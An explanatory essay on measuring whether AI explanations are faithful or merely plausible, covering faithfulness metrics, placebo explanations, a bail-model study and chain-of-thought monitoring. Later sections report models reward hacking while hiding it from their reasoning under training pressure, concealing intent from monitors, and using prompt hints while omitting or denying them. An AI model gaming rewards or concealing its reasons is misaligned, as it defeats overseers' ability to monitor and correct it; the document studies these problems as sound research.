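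### Adding a factor and looking for a mention

Explanations in words need a different test, because they don't assign a score to each part of the input. A common approach is to insert a word into a question and ask the model to answer and explain again. If the word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-72B, a model asked to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Inserting "exultantly" into a sentence about a class on a field trip changed the model's answer, and its explanation used the word. Inserting "greyish" before "building" in a description of a man sweeping the ground changed its answer about whether the man was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

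The original version of the test counts how often an explanation mentions a word that changed the answer. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues use a measure called Phi-CCT, which also considers words that made no difference. It is the correlation between whether each inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

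Suppose researchers insert 100 factors, one at a time, and 20 of them change the answer. The explanations mention 15 of these 20, and also 25 of the 80 that made no difference.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 15 | 5 |
| Did not change it | 25 | 55 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

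phi = (15 × 55 − 5 × 25) / √(20 × 80 × 40 × 60) = 700 / 1,960 ≈ 0.36

A value of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned all the factors that mattered and no others. If they mentioned every factor, the "not mentioned" column would be empty and the top of the fraction would be 20 × 0 − 0 × 80 = 0. The bottom would also be zero, so the correlation would be undefined, but *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) treats it as zero, both in this case and when the explanations mention none of the factors. Mentioning half of the factors at random would also give zero on average, because the explanations would include about 10 of the 20 that mattered and 40 of the 80 that did not.

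The explanations in this example would score 75% on the original test because they mention 15 of the 20 factors that changed the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes objects from pictures instead of adding words, and it describes a third way to score. This method counts a case as a failure only if the answer changed and the explanation left out the reason, which would give 95% here. When answers rarely change, nearly any model scores close to 100% by this method.

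Phi-CCT has its own weakness because the score depends on how many of the inserted factors matter. If the same 20 factors changed the answer but 1,600 others made no difference instead of 80, phi would fall from 0.36 to 0.10, even if the explanations mentioned the same proportion of each group as before and were no worse. Similar imbalances occur in practice. In one of the datasets that Siegel and colleagues used, only 1.4% of insertions changed the model's answer. The effect is greatest for long explanations, since they mention more of the many words that don't matter. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose another measure, F-AUROC, which compares the two mention rates across explanations that the model is asked to give at several lengths. It runs from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1 for perfect ones and doesn't depend on how many factors matter.

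All these versions check only whether the explanation contains the word, so an explanation that mentions "greyish" but misstates its effect still passes. An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the sentence.

### Predicting the model's answers

A direct way to test whether an explanation helps predict behaviour is to have someone make predictions. Mayne and colleagues gave a language model a description of a patient and asked it whether the patient had heart disease, and why. A second model, acting as the observer, saw the patient and the answer, and then a similar patient who differed in at most two respects. It predicted what the first model would say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

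simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

An observer who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. To allow for this, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30. A value of 1 means the observer reached perfect accuracy, and 0 means the explanations did not help. If accuracy had fallen to 0.64, NSG would be −0.20, and the explanations would be misleading. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, but it reflects a change of only 3 cases in every 100, so chance affects it more. All 18 language models that Mayne and colleagues tested had positive scores.

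Applying the measure to the two explanations of the loan refusal gives a clear result. Suppose an observer must predict the bank's decisions on four applicants, each of whom differs from the refused applicant in one respect. The observer assumes that the factor named in the explanation decided the outcome.

| Difference | Bank's decision | Prediction after "you missed a payment" | Prediction after "your postcode is flagged" |
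|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | refuse (score 2) | approve | refuse |
| Unflagged postcode | approve (score 3) | refuse | approve |
| Income of 40,000 | refuse (score 1) | refuse | refuse |
| Income of 50,000 | approve (score 3) | refuse | refuse |

The missed payment leads to one correct prediction out of four, and the postcode leads to three. If the observer would have guessed half the cases correctly without an explanation, NSG is −0.5 for the missed payment and +0.5 for the postcode.

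This verdict depends on which cases the tester chose. With only the two changes of income, each explanation would lead to one correct prediction out of two, and both would have an NSG of 0. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of cases is critical, and they take theirs from real datasets so that the changes are realistic. Cases too far from the original test something other than the explanation. In an example they borrow, a model's reasoning is that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what weight the model assigns to the bill, which the explanation doesn't give.

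NSG also depends on the observer. A loan officer who knows the formula would predict all four decisions without help, so the postcode explanation could not improve the officer's predictions, even though it is as accurate as before. NSG therefore measures how much an explanation adds to what a particular observer already knows. Halpern and Pearl's definition similarly makes explanation relative to the listener.

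### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests of language models' explanations measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests change the model's input and compare its outputs, without examining the computation in between. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answer in one part of the network and its explanation in another, and the two could agree without the explanation describing how the model reached the answer.

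Parcalabescu and Frank also compared the tests on 11 models. On one task, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2-7B's explanations passed as faithful, depending on the test. The older and weaker GPT-2 scored 0% on three tests of its reasoning traces and 100% on two others. Its answers mostly stayed the same after the researchers' changes, which counts as a failure in tests where the answer is supposed to change and a success in the others.

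Some of this spread arises because the tests measure different properties. Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects how the model decided) from causal faithfulness (whether the answer depended on the reasoning the model wrote first). Researchers test causal faithfulness when they add a mistake to a reasoning trace and check whether the answer changes. An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, but it may still accurately describe how the model decided.

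The objection is strong if faithfulness means matching the internal computation, but much weaker if it means predicting behaviour, because the tests observe behaviour. The loan applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, not whether the bank's software used a formula or a table. Cheah and colleagues accept the limitation and use a factor's observable influence on the answer as a proxy for the computation they cannot see.

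The proxy is less reassuring when the aim is to check whether a model conceals its reasons. Siegel and colleagues point out that their tests use common-sense questions, for which an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones that people would find acceptable. A good score on such questions may overestimate how faithful the model would be if its real reason were, for example, a demographic bias.

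Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that gets somewhat closer to the model's internals. It uses SHAP to calculate how much each input word contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They say that this is still a measure of self-consistency. They also think that examining the network itself would not settle whether an explanation is faithful, because it is unclear how much of the network the answer and a faithful explanation would have to share.

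### Models that change their answers

Other critics doubt whether the tests work even as measures of behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests of their time:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

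They presented these as assumptions researchers were making, without endorsing all of them. The bank's formula and its table violate the first assumption, and the film review violates the third because "superb" can replace "excellent".

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that all three fail for large language models. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Removing a comma can change its answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. It may also rely on knowledge from its training instead of the text it was given, and still label a review as positive or negative after someone deletes every word that expresses an opinion.

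Siegel and colleagues removed most of the variation between runs by having their models always choose the most probable next word. But people normally use these models with some randomness, so repeating the test many times with that randomness would be closer to ordinary use. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on seven models, the results of the existing tests varied widely.

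Because models can change their answers in response to trivial edits, these tests need a control. The 2026 study of picture-based tests ran images through the same editing software without removing any object, and found that this altered the models' answers less than removing an object did. Tests with inserted words could use changes that ought not to matter, such as an extra space, as a control. If such changes altered 10 answers in 100, about half of the 20 changed answers in the Phi-CCT example might have had nothing to do with the meaning of the inserted words.

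The tests remain informative even when a model relies on stored knowledge. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them, that is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The evidence is not conclusive, because another word may have led the model to the same answer once those words were removed. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust a verdict on a single explanation from a single run, but it applies much less to averages over many runs with proper controls.

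### When methods and tests disagree

As Bove and colleagues noted, two attribution methods can disagree about a decision even if both are faithful. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. In the study's online survey, 86% of responses showed people either settling disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

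When attribution methods disagree, the reason is often that they calculate different quantities, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). For the bank's postcode penalty, for example, SHAP gives a contribution of −3, while the formula's weight is −4. SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, whereas the weight shows how the score would change if the flag were removed. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a test called infidelity, which squares the difference between the change in score that an attribution predicts and the change that actually occurs. By that test, the weight is perfect and SHAP's value is off by one point, although −3 is correct for the comparison SHAP makes.

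*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same features and compare against the same baseline before treating a disagreement between them as a fault. But a method that ranks the features differently each time it runs with the same settings is defective.

Disagreement among the tests is harder to explain away, because they are supposed to measure the same thing. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of faithfulness gave opposite results on 48% of explanations for a set of common-sense questions, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

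To check whether a test of faithfulness works, researchers need explanations that they already know are faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such explanations by altering what models believe. They might give one copy of a model the false belief that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false belief that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced the term "diagnosticity" for the probability that a test does this.

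Zaman and Srivastava examined seven tests, including the inserted-word test and a version of simulatability, and found that all of them often failed to beat a random baseline. Tests that gave a graded score did better than pass-or-fail tests. This is the most worrying result for the field, but the main experiments used two fairly small models, changed the models' beliefs by putting a false statement in the prompt, and used explanations constructed by the researchers. The tests might do better on explanations that models write themselves.

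Shanklin and colleagues think some disagreement will remain however good the tests become, and that people should choose a test to suit the explanation's purpose. They examine the notices in which US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. One US bank has proposed choosing the reasons by their average Shapley contribution. If our invented bank did this, using the average applicant as its baseline, a notice with room for two reasons would list the postcode (−3) and the income (−2), and leave out the missed payment (−1.5). These happen to be the two factors that could each have reversed the decision. But if other applicants earned 20,000 on average, income would count as +2 in the applicant's favour and drop off the notice, even though an income of 50,000 would still have secured the loan.

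## Plausibility and its conflict with faithfulness

A lender that lists the reasons with the largest Shapley contributions does not consider how applicants will react to them. If it instead tested several versions of the notice and kept the one that applicants found most convincing, it would be selecting for plausibility.

Researchers mostly measure plausibility by asking people to score an explanation on a scale, pick the better of two, or say how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust the algorithm". A cheaper method is to compare the explanation with one that people produced, as DeYoung and colleagues did with film reviews. None of these methods involves examining the model, so an explanation can score well even if it describes a process that never took place.

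Readers also want an explanation to be short and relevant to their question, to include everything important, and to use familiar ideas. These wishes conflict. "Your postcode is flagged" is short and relevant, but leaves out the income and the missed payment. The bank's whole formula is complete, but most of it is irrelevant to what a particular applicant wants to know. "Your postcode had a Shapley value of −3" is precise, but most people wouldn't understand it.

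*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) examines the conflict between brevity and completeness. Participants read a summary, a detailed explanation shown all at once, or a detailed explanation they could open in steps. They felt most comfortable with the summaries. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently help them write better critiques than the summaries did. Those who opened the detail in steps got through much more of it and reported about as much mental effort as those who had only a summary, so comfort was a poor guide to how much readers could take in.

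### Reasons with nothing in them

The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues ran an experiment at a library copying machine. A researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use it. Some heard only the request, some heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to the bare request, 94% to the request with the real reason, and 93% to the request with the empty one.

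*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on software. A "placebic" explanation has the form of a reason but no content. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a request for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten learned that the app used these details to calculate things like a minimum calorie intake, and saw how certain each recommendation was. The app recommended a salad for lunch to everyone.

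| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In a study by Eiband and colleagues, more participants felt they had understood the algorithm after reading nothing about it than after reading something about it. Each group had ten people, so the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers ran no significance tests. All the participants also had a background in IT.

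The placebic explanations also had some content. One told users that they would get the best result with the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who then chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise of a better result rather than to the empty justification.

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, got a different result in a study of 37 school students who used a mathematics website that recommended exercises. One group was told that an exercise matched their level and how many attempts they would probably need. A second group got a placebo explanation, which said only that the algorithm had calculated the exercise, and a third got no reason. The real explanations raised a combined measure of trust above both other groups, but made no significant difference on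 a single direct question about trust. The placebo did no better than giving no reason on any measure, and in this sample the students who received it gave the website the lowest median scores for competence and integrity. Groups of 12 or 13 are too small to rule out a modest placebo effect, but an effect as large as the one in the nutrition app would probably have shown up.

Empty reasons sometimes raise ratings, but nobody has established when. The students may have had more reason to care why they were getting a particular exercise than the app's users had to care about an imaginary mother's lunch. Both teams conclude that studies should include a placebo group. If people prefer a real explanation to none, they may just like being given a reason.

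### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are also poor judges of whether they have understood something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard demonstration, by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth.

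The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not explain it very well. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* partly attributes the overestimate to people confusing knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For example, someone who asks "how does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, and once they know that, they may feel they know how the speaker works.

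Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, reports that explanations of machine learning systems can produce the same illusion in people without technical training. In the loan example, an applicant who gets the three SHAP values has exact numbers and may well feel that the bank's method is now clear. But the applicant would also need the weights and the threshold to work out whether a clean record would have brought approval, and may notice this only when somebody asks.

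According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the illusion of understanding may grow when people wrongly believe a source has explained something deeply, or when they mistake what they could easily look up for what they already know. A program that answers any question fluently within seconds encourages both mistakes. A reader's rating of "I understand this system" is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the reader first had to apply that understanding.

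### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

A short explanation can misstate how a system works or leave things out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes these failures with two terms from logic. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system. "Your missed payment took 3 points off" is fully sound but very incomplete. A simple rule that usually matches a neural network's output may cover every decision, but it is unsound because the network does not follow the rule.

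To see which matters more to users, Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender. It picked artists by finding people with similar listening habits, then chose songs by the votes of 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about things such as a song's tempo or energy. Seventeen people without a computing background listened to up to eight songs with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why the system had recommended it.

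The high-soundness explanations showed some of the actual trees. The medium-soundness explanations showed one tree trained to imitate all 100, and the low-soundness ones showed an imitation that used a single feature, much as a film site might explain a suggestion by genre alone. More complete explanations included more of the similar listeners, the system's certainty, and an outline of the whole process. The researchers then scored each person's understanding of the system by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones.

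People who got the soundest and most complete explanations took three of the top four scores, and only they correctly described how the system chose songs. Most people who got explanations of medium soundness and completeness were among the lowest scorers. Kulesza and colleagues had expected this medium version to do best and the fullest version to overwhelm people. They conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, and that the more complete explanations also seemed more worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, participants found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them.

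With only 17 people split into four groups, the study can only suggest a pattern. The participants also had a researcher beside them asking questions, which gave them a reason to read everything. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who could not influence a system had little interest in any explanation of it. Still, the result is some evidence against the assumption that users prefer a simple but false explanation to a complicated but true one.

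### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Language models can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 multiple-choice common-sense questions and selected for each a wrong answer only slightly worse than the right one. They told three models to convince an audience that the wrong answer was definitely correct. Three online workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation.

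One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. The intended answer is "control", but GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble". Its argument went from two reasonable claims, that governments face many difficulties and that these slow down decisions, to the unreasonable conclusion that "trouble" was definitely correct.

GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. The workers also rated these explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although every answer they supported was wrong. Claude's explanations raised the average only from 3.66 to 3.72, and GPT-3.5's from 3.74 to 3.84. The workers gave their first ratings before reading any explanation, and the questions were the same for all three models, yet the starting averages differ by up to 0.78, which is more than the largest effect. Different workers evidently used the scale differently, and those who start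 near the top have less room to raise their ratings. The before-and-after comparison is sound for each model, but it is poor evidence that GPT-4 was the most persuasive.

Ajwani and colleagues then had a model label the persuasive techniques in the explanations. On the common-sense questions, 90% of GPT-4's explanations compared the answer favourably with the alternatives, and 79% selected evidence that supported it. On a second task, in which a model has to say whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of all three models' explanations reframed the question. Ajwani and colleagues expect that good explanations of right answers may use the same techniques. Miller, for example, thinks an explanation should compare an answer with the alternatives.

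The models were following instructions, so the experiment does not show how often a model misleads people unprompted. It does show that an explanation can be plausible without describing a real decision process. Readers found the explanations factual and fluent, even though no model had chosen these answers for the reasons it gave.

### Does selection favour unfaithful explanations?

It is tempting to conclude that plausibility and faithfulness must conflict. One argument for this has three premises:

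1. An explanation must be simpler than the process it describes.
2. People choose explanation methods, and train models, according to how readers receive the explanations.
3. What pleases readers differs from what drove the decision.

Therefore selection favours unfaithful explanations.

The argument has a gap because its third premise is too weak. Suppose that half of a hundred candidate explanations are faithful, and that ratings have nothing to do with faithfulness. What pleases readers then differs from what drove the decisions, but if a company keeps the ten explanations with the highest ratings, about five will be faithful, the same proportion as before. Selection favours unfaithful explanations only if readers like them better on average, or if the system that writes the explanations finds ways to please readers that reduce accuracy.

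The first premise is right about large neural networks, and arguably about most things. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because any event depends on more causes and conditions than anyone could list. But an incomplete explanation need not be false, as the one-line reasons for the loan refusal showed. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, a simple explanation cannot be complete, but it can still be sound. The premise does establish that somebody has to choose what to leave out, and selection can act on that choice.

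Whether the second premise is true depends on the kind of explanation. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, including answers in which the models explain themselves. But developers try to protect reasoning traces from this kind of training, because they want to read them to catch misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a similar commitment, reproduced in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, to avoid training the company's models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

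Such protection can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic discovered it had exposed about 8% of the reasoning traces of its model Claude Mythos to the reward function, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models. Even a company that tries to keep the second premise false of its reasoning traces may therefore fail, although exposure does not prove damage.

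### Explanations that leave out race

The best evidence for the third premise comes from a study of bail. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use, and which it should ignore, when predicting whether that person would flee or reoffend. The students most often chose race and gender as facts to ignore, and earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court as facts to use. The researchers then built a model that relied on race and gender and ignored the other two.

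They also produced three explanations of the model, each a set of if-then rules that imitated its decisions. All three had high fidelity, meaning here that the rules gave the same prediction as the model in nearly every case. Forty-one of the students then saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
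|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from about ten students, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance in such small groups. A developer who chose the third explanation over the second would gain 78 percentage points of user trust and lose less than one point of fidelity. The students had read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but it evidently did not help much.

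An explanation can leave out race and still predict the decisions because other facts about a person can reveal the same information. Suppose that everyone in the flagged postcodes rents their home and everyone elsewhere owns one. "The bank takes off 4 points for renting" would then predict every decision correctly, although the bank's formula does not mention renting. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead in this way. A test that takes its cases from real applicants, as Mayne and colleagues' does, could not distinguish this explanation from one that cites postcode, because no real applicant rents outside a flagged postcode. The two explanations would predict different scores for a tenant who moved to another area.

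However, the students answered a question about the model, not about the explanation. They may have found the second explanation completely convincing and concluded from it that the model used race. A company that chooses explanations by how much users trust the system afterwards is therefore selecting for reassurance rather than for plausibility in the strict sense. A faithful explanation of a bad system is not reassuring, but when the system is good, the same rule might favour faithful explanations.

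Unfaithful explanations also do not always persuade readers. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and found that fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Kulesza and colleagues' listeners likewise lost trust in the least sound explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six further students explore several explanations of the bail model by asking it questions, for example about defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. The third premise is true of readers who see one account and cannot check it, but less true of people who can compare the account with the system's behaviour.

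### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

In the bail study, people chose among finished explanations, but training a language model can change the text itself. Evidence on this comes from Google, which analysed a small training run, not part of any model it released, in which a penalty for reward hacking had reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check the model's code. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's results.

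Over the run, the features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The figures are worse combined than separately. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of those 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126. By this rough estimate, the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled.

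The model might have mentioned shortcuts less often for some other reason, since reasoning can change in many ways during training. Google therefore examined a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The comparison is less direct evidence about the shortcuts the model took without mentioning them. The finding also comes from one small run, and at the end of it the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts it took.

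OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) similarly reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. Neither company was trying to please readers, but both cases fit the stronger version of the third premise, because the training rewarded reasoning that looked acceptable, and the easiest way to produce it was to change the words and keep the behaviour. Training can also make reasoning more faithful. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to disclose most of the hints it exploited.

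OpenAI recommends not training a model's reasoning to be presentable, even if it is then unfit to show to users, and having a separate model write a cleaned-up summary for them. This protects the developers' view of the model, but shifts the pressure to be presentable onto what users read.

### Models that need no separate explanation

One response to the argument is to reject its first premise and build models that people can read directly. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models. Rudin reasons that if a post-hoc explanation matched a model's calculations in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader cannot tell which.

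This objection is strong against simple models that imitate complicated ones, but weaker against statements about a single decision, because "an income of 50,000 would have secured the loan" can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would add that an explanation can be faithful enough for its purpose without being perfect. But that defence holds only if someone has checked how faithful the explanation is, which an applicant with a letter from the bank has not done.

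The usual reason for not following Rudin's advice is accuracy. Lakkaraju and Bastani state the common view that complex models such as deep neural networks typically outperform interpretable ones, so people will often prefer them. Rudin denies that this holds in general, and finds that simple models often do about as well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of previous offences. The best-known example is a list of three short rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use.

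The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of data. Loan applications and criminal records are lists of meaningful facts, and anyone who wants to use a complicated model on them should have to justify it. Photographs and text consist of pixels and words that mean little individually, and nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a language model does. Rudin's advice would therefore change how banks score applicants but not how chatbots and coding agents work.

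An interpretable model helps users only if they can see it. The bail model was a short set of if-then rules that predicted outcomes with 83.28% accuracy. Almost all the law students who read those rules rejected the model, while those who read only the third explanation accepted it.

### Attributions retold as stories

Another approach is to keep the content of an explanation faithful and improve only its presentation. David Martens and colleagues have proposed giving an attribution, such as a set of SHAP values, to a language model and asking it to write a short narrative for the user, which they call an XAIstory. The attribution calculation determines which factors mattered and by how much, and the language model only makes this readable. If this works, explanations can become more plausible without becoming less faithful.

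Suppose our invented bank passed its three SHAP values to a language model, which wrote:

"Your postcode counted most against you, because borrowers in your area often fall behind on payments. Your income is below that of our typical applicant, so the repayments would have been a strain. A recent missed payment added to our concern."

The letter gives the correct order and direction of the factors. But the SHAP values contain no reason for the postcode penalty, no judgement about strain, and no date for the missed payment. The language model added all three, presumably because the letter would read like a list without them. These additions are what make the letter convincing, but they are justifications rather than causes of the decision. The letter also implies that anyone with this income would have counted as a risk, which a comparison with the bank's average applicant cannot show.

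Such additions can be unreliable. In Kamalov's dementia study, most of what language models inferred from attributions about missing tests was wrong. A bank could adopt Kamalov's remedy and use the scoring model to check the order and direction of the factors in the letter, and any claim about what would have reversed the decision. But it could not check a reason such as "because borrowers in your area often fall behind" this way, since the scoring model has no record of why the penalty exists. The safest course is to forbid the language model to give such reasons, even if this makes the letter duller.

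### A pressure, not a law

An explanation can become more faithful without becoming less plausible, and the reverse. Kulesza and colleagues' listeners are a small example, since the soundest and most complete explanations served them best and they lost trust in the least sound ones. Any short, true statement that a reader finds convincing is another. The evidence from bail and from Gemini supports only the claim that explanations tend to become less accurate when people choose or train them by how they are received and nothing else keeps them accurate.

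How far they drift depends on how strong the selection is. thezvi suspects that companies have not yet put enough pressure on reasoning traces to spoil them for monitoring, though indirect pressure may be making them harder to use. The drift also depends on the order in which a developer applies the tests. Suppose the bank is choosing between three one-line reasons for its letter, and applicants have rated each out of ten (the ratings are invented).

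| Reason given | Rating | Would changing it have reversed the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| "You missed a payment" | 8 | No (score 2) |
| "Your income is too low" | 7 | Yes, at 50,000 |
| "Your postcode is flagged" | 3 | Yes |

If the bank chooses a reason by plausibility ratings alone, it will cite the missed payment, which applicants expect a lender to care about, and some of them will clear their records without changing the decision. If it first discards every reason that would not have reversed the decision and then uses the ratings, it will cite income. That explanation is one point less plausible, but it tells the applicant something true and useful.

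But the bank has still not mentioned the postcode. Nothing in the letter is false, and the applicant could act on it, yet it omits the penalty that an auditor or a journalist would most want to know about, because readers disliked seeing it. A faithfulness check can stop a developer from choosing a false explanation that pleases readers. To also stop the developer from replacing unwelcome facts with pleasing ones, somebody has to decide in advance which facts the explanation must include.

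## Whether language models can say why they answered as they did

When a language model explains its own answer, it supplies both the facts and the wording, whereas a bank can decide in advance which facts its letters must include. Researchers disagree about how much the model's explanation reflects what produced the answer.

### Hints that went unmentioned

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models prompts in which the correct answer to every example question came first. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models then favoured the first option in new questions. When asked to explain, they generally gave reasons why that option was correct and did not mention the pattern in the examples.

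Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. They put hints about the answer in the prompt and checked whether the traces mentioned them. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hints while using them.

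*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to try option C first, and the trace might then record a real calculation that confirms C. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, such a trace would be sound but incomplete. But these tests count only cases where the hint changed the answer, so a trace that omits the hint leaves out the most important fact for a reader who wants to know what changed the answer.

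A model may also mention a hint in its reasoning trace but leave it out of its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
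| In neither | 11.8% |

Readers would have learned of the hint from almost nine in ten traces and about one in three answers. The traces revealed the hint much more often than those in Chen and colleagues' study, but the rates varied widely with the model and the type of hint, so neither figure is a general disclosure rate.

The gap matters because users of Claude and of OpenAI's hosted reasoning models see at most a summary of the trace, which might omit the trace's mention of a hint. The study compared raw traces with answers, so it does not show how often summaries would omit it.

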